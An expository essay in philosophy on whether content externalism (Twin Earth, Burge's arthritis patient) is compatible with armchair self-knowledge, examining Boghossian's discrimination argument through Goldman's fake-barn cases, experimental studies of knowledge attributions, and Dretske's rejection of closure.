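# Knowing one's own thoughts without telling them apart from near-identical ones: the discrimination argument and its replies

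## What externalism says about thoughts, and why it seems to threaten self-knowledge

Content externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on her physical surroundings and community, and not only on what goes on inside her body. On this view, two people could be identical cell for cell and still think different thoughts. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether externalism is compatible with the common assumption that a person can know what she is thinking without checking her surroundings. The discrimination argument is one of the main reasons for doubting that it is. According to this argument, a person thinking about water cannot, by reflection alone, distinguish her thought from one about a look-alike liquid, so she does not know by reflection alone that she is thinking about water.

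The content of a thought is what follows the word "that" in a report of it. If one person believes that it is raining and another hopes that it is raining, their states of mind differ in kind but share a content. Everyone agrees that surroundings cause people to have the thoughts they have. Externalists make the stronger claim that surroundings can be part of what makes a thought the thought it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this with a mosquito bite. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that matched a bite in every internal respect, but it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it. Whether someone has cancer, by contrast, is a fact about her body alone, even if radiation caused it. Externalists hold that thinking about water is more like having a mosquito bite than like having cancer, because it depends on something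 outside the body.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. In the year 1750, it is just like Earth, down to a duplicate of every inhabitant, except that its rivers and oceans contain XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes exactly like water but is not H2O. A man on Earth named Oscar has a duplicate there, Twin Oscar. Both use the word "water", and in 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that the word still refers to different things. Oscar refers to H2O, though he has never heard of hydrogen. If he pointed at a pool of XYZ and said "That's water", he would be saying something false. Twin Oscar refers to XYZ, which philosophers call "twater" to distinguish it from water.

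Putnam was writing about words, and Colin McGinn extended the argument to thoughts two years later. When Oscar sincerely says that water quenches thirst, he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst. Twin Oscar, making the same sounds, expresses a belief that is true if and only if XYZ does. Both beliefs are true, but if XYZ did not quench thirst, Twin Oscar's would be false and Oscar's would still be true. So the two men have different beliefs even though they are internally identical.

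The step from reference to content needs a principle, roughly that thoughts with the same content must be about the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* concede that some philosophers may reject this principle, though it underlies many of the thought experiments. The notes also point out that neither man is thinking about chemistry. Oscar will agree that water is delicious but will have no idea what to make of "H2O is delicious". So neither man could find the difference between his thought and his twin's by spelling his own thought out more fully.

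Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a parallel case about the social world. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that "arthritis" applies only to inflammation of the joints, he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations and saying the same words, growing up among people who use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in that community the man has no thoughts about arthritis, because he has had no way of picking up the concept. He instead believes, correctly, that he has *tharthritis* in his thigh, to use the later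 name for the broader ailment.

Burge's case supports what philosophers call social externalism, and Putnam's supports what they call natural-kind externalism. Burge's case also avoids a problem with Putnam's. The human body is about 60 per cent water, so Oscar and Twin Oscar cannot be quite identical inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* brings out that both cases start from the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. This ignorance makes externalism attractive, but it also raises the problem about self-knowledge, because part of what the thinker does not know helps determine what she thinks.

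Externalism is the more popular view, but there is no consensus. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 58 per cent of the 1,514 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, and 26 per cent internalism, the view that content depends only on the thinker's internal make-up. Some philosophers reject Burge's and Putnam's verdicts outright. Tim Crane, for example, holds that the patient has the same broad concept in both communities. Others grant that thoughts have the contents externalists describe, but add a second, "narrow" content that depends only on the thinker's internal make-up and that Oscar and Twin Oscar share. Someone who accepts the verdicts also need not be an externalist about every thought. For example, it is hard to imagine surroundings in which a duplicate of someone who believes that something exists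 would fail to believe the same.

### Knowing one's thoughts from the armchair

Armchair knowledge is knowledge a person has without using her five senses to investigate the world. Pure mathematics is the standard example, and most philosophers in this debate count introspective knowledge of one's own mind as another.

There is a strong case for counting our immediate awareness of our own thoughts as knowledge, and it is accepted even by Paul Boghossian, who opposes the easy reconciliation with externalism. His *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) asks the reader to think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. The reader knows at once what she has thought. Gilbert Ryle had claimed that people learn about their own minds as they learn about other people's, by noticing patterns in behaviour. Boghossian's example is awkward for Ryle because the thought has not yet had time to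 affect any behaviour, so if self-knowledge had to rest on behaviour, the reader would not know what she thought until later, if ever.

Boghossian adds a more general argument that not all self-knowledge can be inferred from evidence. Suppose that it all were, and that a justified believer must herself grasp how her evidence supports her belief. To be justified in thinking that she believes one thing, she would first need to know that she believes another, which serves as her evidence. That knowledge is also about her own mind, so it would need further evidence of the same sort, and so on without end. Unlike the example of the composers, this argument depends on a demanding conception of justification, which about half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey reject or lean against.

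People can still deceive themselves and have thoughts they never notice, but many of these failures concern something other than content. In *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, Gibbons (1996) separates how a person knows *what* she believes from how she knows that she *believes* it, as opposed to hoping it or merely entertaining it. A man may be wrong about whether he really wants a promotion while having no doubt that the question is about a promotion. The discrimination argument concerns the first kind of knowledge, knowledge of what one thinks.

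### The argument

Burge anticipated the difficulty in "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988). He considered a person who is moved between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it, and who stays in each place long enough for his thoughts to change. This person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts" (quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, 2004). The notes use a comparison to explain why this is puzzling. Whether someone is standing to the left of a table is a fact about her relation to her surroundings, and it would be astonishing if she could discover it by introspection. If externalists are right, whether she believes that she has arthritis or tharthritis is also partly a fact about her relation to her surroundings, yet people routinely expect to know by introspection what they believe.

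One quick argument from this puzzle against self-knowledge fails. According to this argument, a person can know that she is thinking about water only if she knows that her concept is the concept of water and not of twater. Which concept it is depends on which liquid has been causing her thoughts, and she could learn that only by investigating the liquid. Burge replied that perceptual knowledge does not require knowledge of the conditions that make it possible, and that self-knowledge need not either. Boghossian agrees that the argument is too quick. Someone can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand without first making sure that there are no forgeries in the neighbourhood, and without being able to tell a dime from every imaginable counterfeit.

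On a common account of knowledge, a person who knows something must be able to rule out only the *relevant* alternatives. These are possibilities that are incompatible with what the person believes and realistic enough in their situation to need ruling out. A perfect forgery that nobody has ever made is not a relevant alternative. Given this notion, the argument needs only two premises.

1. If externalism is true, a thinker cannot tell from the armchair her present thought from every relevant alternative to it.
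2. If a thinker cannot tell from the armchair her present thought from every relevant alternative to it, she does not know from the armchair what she is thinking.

It follows that if externalism is true, she does not know from the armchair what she is thinking. The argument has the form "if A then B, if B then C, so if A then C", so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. A convinced externalist could respond by giving up armchair knowledge of thoughts. Someone surer of that knowledge than of any theory of content could instead conclude that externalism is false. Boghossian does neither. He calls the result a paradox, does not seriously doubt that people know their own minds, and admits that he cannot see how they do it.

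Incompatibilists, who hold that externalism and armchair self-knowledge cannot both be true, need both premises. Compatibilists, who hold that both can be true, need to reject only one premise, and *Self-knowledge, Discriminability, and Demonstrative Thoughts* (2020) sorts their replies by which one they reject. A compatibilist can deny premise 1 by arguing that twater thoughts are not normally relevant alternatives. An ordinary person on Earth has to tell thoughts about water from thoughts about, say, gin, and she can do that from the armchair. Or a compatibilist can deny premise 2, granting that the thinker cannot tell her thought from a relevant twin but maintaining that she knows what it is anyway.

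Boghossian supports premise 1 in two stages, the first of which concerns what introspection could detect. If every coin in a currency had the same metal, size, shape and design, and a coin's value depended only on which mint struck it, looking at a coin would never reveal whether it was worth five cents or ten. We can tell what a real dime is worth by looking only because its value goes along with visible marks such as the words "ten cents". Thoughts about water and thoughts about twater have no such marks, since they feel the same and differ in their history.

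Boghossian's coin case relies only on the principle that merely inspecting a thing does not reveal its relations to other things. This principle is narrower than the one that made the quick argument fail, because it does not require anyone to know the facts on which a property depends. A person can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged.

In the second stage, Boghossian has to show that the twater thought is a relevant alternative, and he uses Burge's traveller between the planets to do so. For such a person the other thought is a live possibility, whether or not he suspects it. Boghossian compares him to someone who is unaware that counterfeit money is circulating nearby. To count as knowing that his dime is a dime, this person must be able to rule out that it is counterfeit. Boghossian adds that the requirement holds even if the person lacks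 the concept of counterfeit money. This matters because a traveller who has lost his old concept cannot even formulate the alternative he is supposed to rule out.

If this support for premise 1 works, it shows only that an externalist must accept the premise for people in the traveller's position. Gibbons notes that the argument establishes only that externalism would make knowledge of our thoughts more vulnerable to accidents of circumstance than anyone had supposed, not that it would deprive everyone of that knowledge. To extend the argument to someone who has never left Earth, an incompatibilist has to show that twater thoughts are relevant alternatives for her too.

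The argument applies to more than externalism. Boghossian thinks self-knowledge would be no more secure if content were fixed from within. The leading account of such content identifies a thought by its causal role, meaning how it interacts with other thoughts and with behaviour, and a person can no more inspect a thought's causal role than its history. On that account, she could not even know directly that she was thinking about water and not about gin, and thinking about gin is a relevant alternative for everybody. Boghossian takes this to deepen the paradox, but it could equally count against the picture of self-knowledge as a kind of looking. Burge had already rejected that picture, holding that when a person judges that she is thinking that water is a liquid, she thinks the thought she reports in the very act of judging.

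Two related arguments against externalism are separate from the discrimination argument. In his argument from memory against Burge, Boghossian claims that if a traveller has forgotten nothing but cannot say tomorrow what he thought today, he never knew it. The other argument is that externalism and self-knowledge together would let people learn facts about the outside world, such as that water exists, by reflection alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* treats this as one of the two main lines of attack.

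### Being wrong, being unable to tell, and not knowing

Writers on the subject often confuse three different failings. The discrimination argument does not imply that people must often be mistaken about what they are thinking, though Mulnix (2011) opens *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* by charging externalism with that consequence. When Twin Oscar reflects on his thought, he uses the same concept in the reflection as in the thought itself, so he correctly judges that he is thinking that *twater* is wet. Oscar, in the same way, correctly judges that he is thinking that water is wet. A traveller who has fully acquired the local concept also judges his thoughts correctly, as the locals do.

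Being unable to tell two things apart limits a person's ability to sort one from the other, but it is not a mistake about either of them, and she may live with it all her life without forming a false belief. It does not always prevent knowledge either. The owner of an ordinary dime knows that it is a dime, even though he could not tell it from a perfect forgery.

A person can believe something true without knowing it. The man with a genuine dime in a town full of fakes correctly believes that he has a dime, but on Boghossian's view he does not know it. Even a belief that could not have been false may not be knowledge. Someone who guesses that 1,009 is a prime number believes a necessary truth but does not know it. So an externalist cannot answer the argument merely by pointing out that people are always right about their present thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic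 Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* records the objection that an infallible judgement does not obviously count as knowledge, and that some ability to discriminate, or some further warrant, seems necessary too.

Premise 2 links the inability to tell two thoughts apart to a lack of self-knowledge, and nearly all of its appeal comes from perception. The lecture notes on Burge set the pair of beliefs about arthritis and tharthritis beside a pair of sights: a barn and a false front built to look like one. A person may be unable to tell the two apart by sight alone. Whether that prevents her from knowing by sight that she is looking at a barn depends on where she is standing and on what exactly knowledge requires of her there.

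## The driver among fake barns, and three ways to say what he lacks

The comparison between look-alike thoughts and look-alike barns goes back to Goldman's (1976) paper on knowledge gained by sight, *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Goldman argued that a true belief formed by looking is knowledge only if the person can tell what he sees from the other things it might realistically have been. Premise 2 of the discrimination argument applies the same requirement to introspection, so the argument depends heavily on what the barn case supports, and how firmly.

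### Henry and the façades

In Goldman's example, Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming things as they come into view, including a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn. The barn is real and in full view, Henry has excellent eyesight, and there is little traffic to distract him. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades, which have no back walls or interiors but look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across any of them yet, but if one had stood in place of the real barn, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects his readers to take back the claim that Henry knows.

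It is not obvious why the façades should make a difference. Henry has the same true belief and the same evidence in both versions, so anyone who equates knowledge with justified true belief must give the same verdict in both. Goldman's own earlier theory doesn't separate them either, because it required a causal connection between the fact and the belief, and the barn causes Henry's belief whether or not there are façades nearby. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the difference to luck, since Henry could easily have pointed at a façade. Goldman considered a similar idea, Peter Unger's view that a person knows something when it is no accident that he is right about it, but thought that "accident" needed explaining first.

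Goldman's own explanation was that Henry cannot tell the barn from a relevant alternative. He linked knowing to telling things apart, an old sense of "know" found in Hamlet's "I know a hawk from a handsaw". From the road, Henry could not tell a barn from a façade in an ordinary district either, but there a façade is not a relevant alternative.

Henry could be looking at a fake wherhe is, since someone could have put one up anywhere. The façades around him make that possibility relevant or, as Goldman adds more cautiously, make us consider it relevant. Goldman asks what we should say if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and none existed now. He doesn't answer, but he describes two views of what an answer would be. On one view, the meaning of "know" includes rules that determine which alternatives Henry has to exclude, given a full description of his circumstances.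 On the other, there are no such rules, only psychological regularities in which alternatives people take seriously. People are more inclined to consider an alternative if it is likely, if it resembles the actual situation, or if they have just been discussing it, as a philosophy class might discuss Descartes's evil demon.

Goldman leaned toward the second view, though he stayed officially neutral. If that view is right, an incompatibilist may make twater thoughts relevant for her audience just by describing Twin Earth. Someone who had not heard her description could still correctly say that Oscar knows what he is thinking.

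### Judy, Trudy and a dachshund

In Goldman's other main example, Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. She has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have been there instead. If Sam regularly gets the twins right, he knows that this is Judy, even if he has no idea which features he is relying on, but if he often mixes them up, he is right about her by accident and does not know. For Goldman, the crucial question is what Sam would have believed if he had seen Trudy instead. If he would have taken her for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy.

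Whether two things are distinguishable depends on who is looking, and the twins' mother can tell them apart. The twins example also shows what Goldman means by an alternative. He imagines a different woman, Trudy, standing where Judy is, rather than Judy herself being Trudy, which makes little sense. Likewise, the barn Henry points at could hardly have been a papier-mâché façade, but a façade could have stood in its place. So the belief to assess is something like "there is a barn over there", which Henry could have held about either building.

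The question about what Sam would have believed needs refining, because an alternative counts against a belief only if it would produce that belief through the same appearance, or one that differs in no way that matters to the belief. For example, a man looks across a field at a dachshund and correctly believes that he sees a dog. Wolves frequent the field, and he tends to mistake wolves for dogs, so there is a relevant alternative in which he would falsely believe that he was seeing a dog. Yet it would be absurd to deny on that account that he knows the dachshund is a dog. Goldman's explanation is that a wolf would look quite different to him, so he would reach the same belief in a different way.

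Goldman also doubted that an ability to discriminate is always enough for knowledge. He imagines that Sam bangs his head and, without realising it, starts to identify Judy by a mole over her left eye, which she happens to develop that day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that he would know Judy when he saw her, because he had acquired the ability by a fluke.

### Three diagnoses

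People who accept Goldman's verdict on Henry can still disagree about the general rule behind it. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguished two possible rules in their 1994 reply to the discrimination argument, and Stubbs sets out both in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge* (2021). We can compare them by supposing that ten buildings in the district look like barns from the road and that nine of these are façades. Henry's method is to believe that something is a barn whenever it looks like one.

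According to the evidence test, a person does not know that *p* if she bases her belief on evidence compatible with some relevant alternative, *q*. In Henry's case, *p* is that there is a barn over there and *q* is that there is a façade. His evidence is the way the building looks. All ten buildings look that way, so his evidence is compatible with *q*, and he does not know that there is a barn. This result assumes that his evidence is only the look of the building. If it included the fact that he was seeing a barn, it would rule out a façade.

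Under the tracking test, a person does not know that *p* if, given her justification, she would still believe that *p* were some relevant alternative true. Henry fails this test too, because if a façade stood where the barn is, he would have the same view from the car and still believe that there is a barn. He would make that mistake at nine of the ten buildings he might have pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the test with Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge has to track the truth.

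A third approach looks at Henry's method. Stubbs, using definitions from the philosopher Jessica Brown, calls a method locally reliable if there is no relevant alternative in which it would lead the person to hold this same belief falsely. A method is globally reliable if it is also locally reliable for a range of similar beliefs. Henry's method is not locally reliable, because a façade could have stood in the barn's place. It is not globally reliable either, because if he pointed at each of the ten buildings in turn and thought "there is a barn over there", nine of his ten beliefs would be false.

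Local reliability is nearly the same idea as tracking. Both concern whether Henry would believe falsely in a relevant alternative, and they differ only in whether we hold fixed his method or his justification. Global reliability also depends on his other beliefs. A belief that could not itself have been false might still not be knowledge if the method behind it produces false beliefs in similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* notes that Goldman's later account of knowledge, from 1986, combined both kinds of reliability, though philosophers dispute whether knowledge needs the global kind.

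The figure of nine false beliefs in ten also depends on which of Henry's beliefs we count. If he has correctly identified 990 barns elsewhere, then with the ten buildings in this district his method has produced nine false beliefs in a thousand, an error rate below one per cent. Calling the method unreliable assumes that his record in this district matters rather than his record as a whole. Deciding which record matters is much the same problem as deciding which alternatives are relevant.

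The proportion of façades affects some tests more than others. If nine of the ten buildings were real and one was a façade, Henry's method would give nine true beliefs in ten, and someone who thinks of reliability as a success rate might accept that he knows. He would still fail the evidence test, as long as the single façade remained a relevant alternative. He would also not count as locally reliable on Brown's definition, which does not allow for occasional errors.

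In the district as first described, where nine in ten apparent barns are façades, Henry fails every test, so the case cannot show which test is correct or whether knowledge requires passing more than one. This matters because the tests can give different results when the alternative situation would also change the belief. Henry would have the same concept of a barn whichever building he was looking at, but an externalist can say that a traveller on Twin Earth would correctly judge that he was thinking about twater. An incompatibilist therefore needs the evidence test, or one equally strict, and Henry's failure supports that test no better than it supports the tracking test.

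### Do people agree that Henry does not know?

Not all philosophers agree that Henry lacks knowledge. David Lewis does, but William Lycan is a notable dissenter. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), who mention both in *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments*, knew of no study showing that most philosophers share the verdict. Some later experimental evidence suggests that even epistemologists tend to attribute knowledge in cases of this kind.

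Colaço and colleagues put a version of the story to 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York City parks. Their driver, Gerald, points out a cow and a house to his son. A tornado has destroyed most of the nearby buildings, and the townspeople have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. In some versions Gerald has not yet encountered a façade, and in others he has already encountered many. Each participant read one version and answered questions about either the house, which is real, or the cow, which served as a clear case of knowledge. Participants rated whether Gerald knew what he had seen, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers analysed the answers of the 169 people who agreed that Gerald thought he saw the cow or house and that he did see it.

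| | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| No façades encountered yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Many façades encountered | 5.19 | 4.51 |

The façades lowered people's ratings, but the average ratings for the house were still above the midpoint of 3. The number of façades Gerald had encountered made no detectable difference. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers varied how many façades he had encountered, not how many there were in the area.

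Age made a larger difference. Participants aged 30 or under rated the house 4.89 on average and the cow 4.93, as if the façades did not matter. Those over 30 rated the house 3.64 and the cow 5.34. Colaço and colleagues suggest several explanations without choosing between them, including that older people are more averse to risk or have more often found that they did not know what they thought they knew. Ratings for the house also varied widely, with standard deviations above 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the average of 4.11 may reflect disagreement between people more than a mild confidence they all shared.

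In *Knowledge and Luck*, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) asked 135 people in the United States, recruited online, whether an ecologist named Darrel "knows" or "only believes" that the animal he sees through binoculars is a red speckled ground squirrel. In one version, he is right and there are no look-alikes. In another, he is right, but prairie dogs with the same red markings have recently invaded the park. In the third, he is looking at one of the prairie dogs. Eighty-one per cent said that Darrel knew when there were no look-alikes, 67 per cent when there were look-alikes but he was right, and 16 per cent when he was wrong.

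The difference between 81 and 67 per cent was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that a failed threat to someone's getting the truth does not significantly affect whether people credit him with knowledge. But with only about 45 people reading each version, they could easily have missed a real difference of that size. They suspected this too, and ran a larger experiment with 813 people and seven stories. In the relevant pair of stories, 90 per cent attributed knowledge when there was no threat and 83 per cent when there was a failed one, again not a significant difference. However, the threat was now a thief who tries and fails to steal a diamond from a shopper's pocket. This is quite different from Henry's situation, because the shopper is in no danger of mistaking a fake for a diamond.

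Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) did find a difference in a much larger study, *Registered Replication Report*. They tested 4,724 people in 19 regions of the world with three stories, including the squirrel story. The odds of a participant attributing knowledge were 1.86 times higher in ordinary cases than in cases with look-alikes. The squirrel story produced the smallest effect, but it was about as large as in the original experiment, so the earlier gap of 14 percentage points was probably real. About 43 per cent of participants did not attribute knowledge even in the ordinary cases, which makes it hard to say that people overwhelmingly credit someone in Henry's position with knowledge.

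Repeated mistakes do not seem to change people's minds either. In *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases* (Turri 2017), people read about someone who misidentifies several fakes before correctly identifying a genuine item, and they still tended to say that she knew. The case people read beforehand may matter more. Colaço and colleagues report an experiment by Jennifer Wright in which most people attributed knowledge to the driver after reading an unclear case, but only a minority did so after a clear one. They speculate that Wright's participants may have been more reluctant to attribute knowledge because all the other barns in her version were fakes, which made the driver's luck more obvious.

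Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne had cast doubt on the verdict in 2005 by working through variations on the story instead of surveying people. They argued that our concept of knowledge had never yielded a "stable negative verdict" on Goldman's story, and Colaço and colleagues quote them with approval. The façades could be in the next county, or there could be only one among a hundred barns, or they could all be on a road that Henry would never have taken. At some point in such variations it seems clear that he knows, but it is hard to say where or why.

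### What a weak verdict does to the argument

If Henry does know, then a person can know what he is looking at without being able to tell it from a relevant look-alike, and the incompatibilist can no longer use the barn case to support premise 2. Boghossian's case of a man with a genuine dime in a town full of counterfeits would not help either, because it has the same structure as Henry's. Premise 2 might still be true of thoughts, but it would need other support, and it would be odd if introspection had to meet a stricter standard than sight.

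The experiments show that people disagree about whether Henry knows, and that look-alikes make them somewhat less willing to say he does. They don't show that he knows. But such a modest effect fits poorly with premise 2, which is a strict rule and not a matter of degree, and gives it only weak support. The effect does suggest that the ability to discriminate matters to some extent.

Turri draws a much bolder conclusion, that such findings may be "the final exhibit in a conclusive case for abandoning reliabilism", the view that knowledge has to come from a reliable process (quoted in the abstract of a talk by David Rose in Washington University in St. Louis' *WIPS* series). This seems too quick, because a reliabilist who counts Henry's successes over his whole life, and not just in this district, can agree with the people who say that he knows. Reliabilism about justified belief, at least,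 is still a leading theory, according to Beddor's *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026).

An incompatibilist might do better to appeal to Sam and the twins. It is hard to believe that Sam knows he is looking at Judy if he regularly mistakes Trudy for her. None of these experiments tested that case, and Turri's result about repeated mistakes is a reason not to be too sure how people would judge it. But the verdict that Sam doesn't know is convincing largely because of his poor record, and someone thinking about water has never mistaken a twater thought for a water thought. If she has also never left Earth, she is more like a visitor to an ordinary zoo who correctly identifies a zebra but could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule.

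## The zebra that might be a painted mule, and Dretske's account of knowledge

A woman takes her son to the zoo and, at a pen marked "Zebras", tells him that the animals inside are zebras. They are, and most people would say that she knows this. If the animals are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly painted to look like zebras. But she has not checked them for paint, and a painted mule would look just the same from where she is standing. Fred Dretske published this case in 1970 and concluded that she knows that the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

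Nobody at this zoo has been painting mules, so the woman is in a better position than Goldman's driver among the façades. The case still raises a problem that also applies to thoughts about water. Suppose someone knows from the armchair that her thought is about water, and also knows that if a thought is about water, it is not about twater. Then she should be able to work out from the armchair that her thought is not about twater. If she cannot know that from the armchair, it seems that she never knew from the armchair that her thought was about water. An incompatibilist who argues this way does not have to show that twater thoughts are relevant alternatives for her. Dretske's theory of knowledge blocks the argument because it allows her to know what her thought is about without being able to know everything that follows from that.

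### Conclusive reasons

The incompatibilist relies on a principle called closure. Roughly, if a person knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, she has all the evidence she needs to know the second. Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, points out that regret does not work like this. Tom regrets drinking three martinis last night. He knows that if he drank three martinis, he drank something, but he does not regret drinking something. Dretske thinks knowledge, like regret, does not extend to everything a person knows to follow.

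Dretske was led to this view by a condition on knowledge that he was already relying on in 1970 and described in "Conclusive Reasons" a year later. To know something on the basis of a reason, a person needs that reason to be conclusive. R is a conclusive reason for P if R would not be true unless P were true. The woman's reason is that it looks to her as though there is a zebra in the pen. If there were no zebra, the pen would be empty or would hold some other animal, such as an antelope, and it would not look that way. So she has a conclusive reason to believe that there is a zebra. But if there were a painted mule in the pen, it would still look to her as though there were a zebra, so the animal's look is not a conclusive reason to believe that it is not a painted mule.

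This is consistent because, when we ask what would have happened if things had been different, we normally imagine the smallest change that would make the difference. Putting a painted mule in the pen is one way of having no zebra in it, but keeping antelopes there would be a smaller change. We consider the painted mule only if someone specifically asks about it.

Dretske applies his condition to a person's reasons, whereas Nozick applied a similar one to her belief. Saul Kripke's example against Nozick shows why this difference matters. A driver sees a red barn in a district that also contains barn façades, none of them red. He would not believe that it was a red barn unless it were one, but he could easily have mistaken a façade for a barn. So on Nozick's theory he could know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn, which is an embarrassing result even for someone who rejects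 closure. Dretske looks at what causes the driver's belief. If the driver believes that it is a barn because it looks like a red barn, then he knows that it is a barn, since nothing in the district would look like a red barn without being one.

Few philosophers have accepted Dretske's condition, as he admits, so he also argues that closure would leave people knowing almost nothing. At a party, a guest can see that there is wine left in a bottle, even though coloured water would look the same. Closure requires her to know that it is not coloured water, but she need not know this by sight. She may know it from having tasted the wine. Other consequences seem impossible to know from any source. If there are cookies in a jar, there is a material world, but nobody finds out that there is a material world by looking in a jar. Similarly, someone can learn from a friend that her tyre is flat, but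 she does not learn from the friend that anything exists outside her own mind. Dretske calls these consequences heavyweight implications. He gives up closure because, if people had to know these implications to know about cookies and tyres, they would know about neither. He still accepts that people can usually extend their knowledge by deduction.

This argument works better for the material world than for the mule. The woman could find out whether the animal is a painted mule by wiping it with a wet cloth. Likewise, a chemist could find out whether the liquid in our rivers is H2O or XYZ. So a person may well be able to know that her thoughts are not about twater, though not by reflection alone.

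### Information under fixed conditions

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske replaced conclusive reasons with information, after a counterexample by Raymond Martin forced him to reformulate his theory. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines knowledge gained by perception as belief caused by information. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

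P(*s* is F, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F, given *k* alone) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain and it was not certain already.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because information would otherwise be lost as people passed it on. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. If one signal made it 0.91 probable that a second had occurred, and the second made some fact 0.91 probable, the first might make that fact only about 0.83 probable. The first signal would then not carry the information that the fact was true, even though each step met the 0.9 threshold. He also considers a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red, although it very probably is.

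Dretske argues that a signal can meet this standard even though the spring in a gauge could always break or a prankster could tamper with the gauge. We can measure information, he says, only if we treat some conditions as fixed. He calls these channel conditions. Any possibility they exclude is, on his account, an irrelevant alternative with a probability of 0. He admits that the choice of conditions is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

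Suppose that a zoo has 1,000 pens, of which 500 hold a zebra, 499 hold an antelope and one holds a painted mule. Before the woman looks into a pen chosen at random, the probability that it holds a zebra is 0.5. When she sees a striped animal, this rises to 500/501, or about 0.998, but information requires a probability of 1. If we treat it as fixed that the zoo does not paint mules, the probability rises to 1, and she receives the information that the animal is a zebra. But she does not receive the information that it is not a painted mule, because the probability of that was already 1 before she looked. Without the fixed condition, seeing a striped animal raises the probability of a painted mule from one in 1,000 to one in 501. This supports Dretske's view that the look of the animal is no evidence against a painted mule.

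The theory is much stricter when an alternative is relevant. Dretske, like Goldman, denies that a person can know by sight who someone is if it could have been a twin she cannot tell apart from him. For Dretske, this holds even if the twin was very unlikely to be there. So if twater thoughts are relevant alternatives for Burge's traveller, Dretske's theory does not help him.

### From zebras to water

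We can apply Dretske's condition to thought by taking a person's awareness of her own thought as her reason. Suppose a woman who has always lived on Earth is thinking that water is wet. If she were not thinking about water, she would be thinking about something like gin or her lunch, and her thought would seem different to her. So she has a conclusive reason to believe that she is thinking about water. But a thought about twater would seem exactly the same to her, so she has no conclusive reason to believe that her thought is not about twater. As long as twater thoughts are not relevant alternatives for her, she can know that she is thinking about water without knowing that she is not thinking about twater.

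Unlike the zoo visitor, who would have been wrong about a painted mule, the woman would still have been right about her own thoughts if she had grown up with twater. It therefore matters what we count as her reason. If it is only how the thought strikes her, she would have had the same reason on Twin Earth. If it is the thought itself, which she thinks again in reporting it, she would have had a different reason there, and her actual reason is also a conclusive reason to believe that she isn't thinking about twater. An externalist who counts the thought itself as her reason can accept Dretske's condition without denying closure in this case.

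### The odd sentence

On Dretske's account, someone could truly say, "I know I am thinking about water, but not that I am not thinking about twater." Keith DeRose called such sentences abominable conjunctions. In a standard example, someone says that she knows she has hands but not that she isn't a handless brain in a vat. Dretske agrees that these sentences are ridiculous but thinks they could still be true. He compares them to "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it", which is true of a refrigerator that contains only gas molecules. It sounds absurd because calling a refrigerator empty leads us to expect that only food and the like count as things in it. Similarly, someone who says she knows she has hands is normally setting aside the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, so it is jarring when she then raises it.

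John Hawthorne, who debated closure with Dretske, replies that this could explain only why people avoid *saying* such things. If he thinks someone knows one thing and has deduced another from it, he actually believes she knows what she deduced. He defends the principle that if a person knows P and competently deduces Q from it, coming to believe Q on that basis while still knowing P, then she knows Q.

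Hawthorne also argues that anyone who gives up closure must give up the even more obvious principle that a person who knows a conjunction can know each half of it. His example is a glass of wine, but the argument also works for thoughts. "This thought is about water" is equivalent to "this thought is about water and not about twater", so a conclusive reason for one is a conclusive reason for the other, and Dretske has no reason to deny that a person can know both. The woman can therefore know that her thought is about water and not about twater. Yet on Dretske's account she cannot know that it is not about twater. This is harder to accept than the original odd sentence, and the refrigerator example does not help explain it, because what she already knows is partly about twater.

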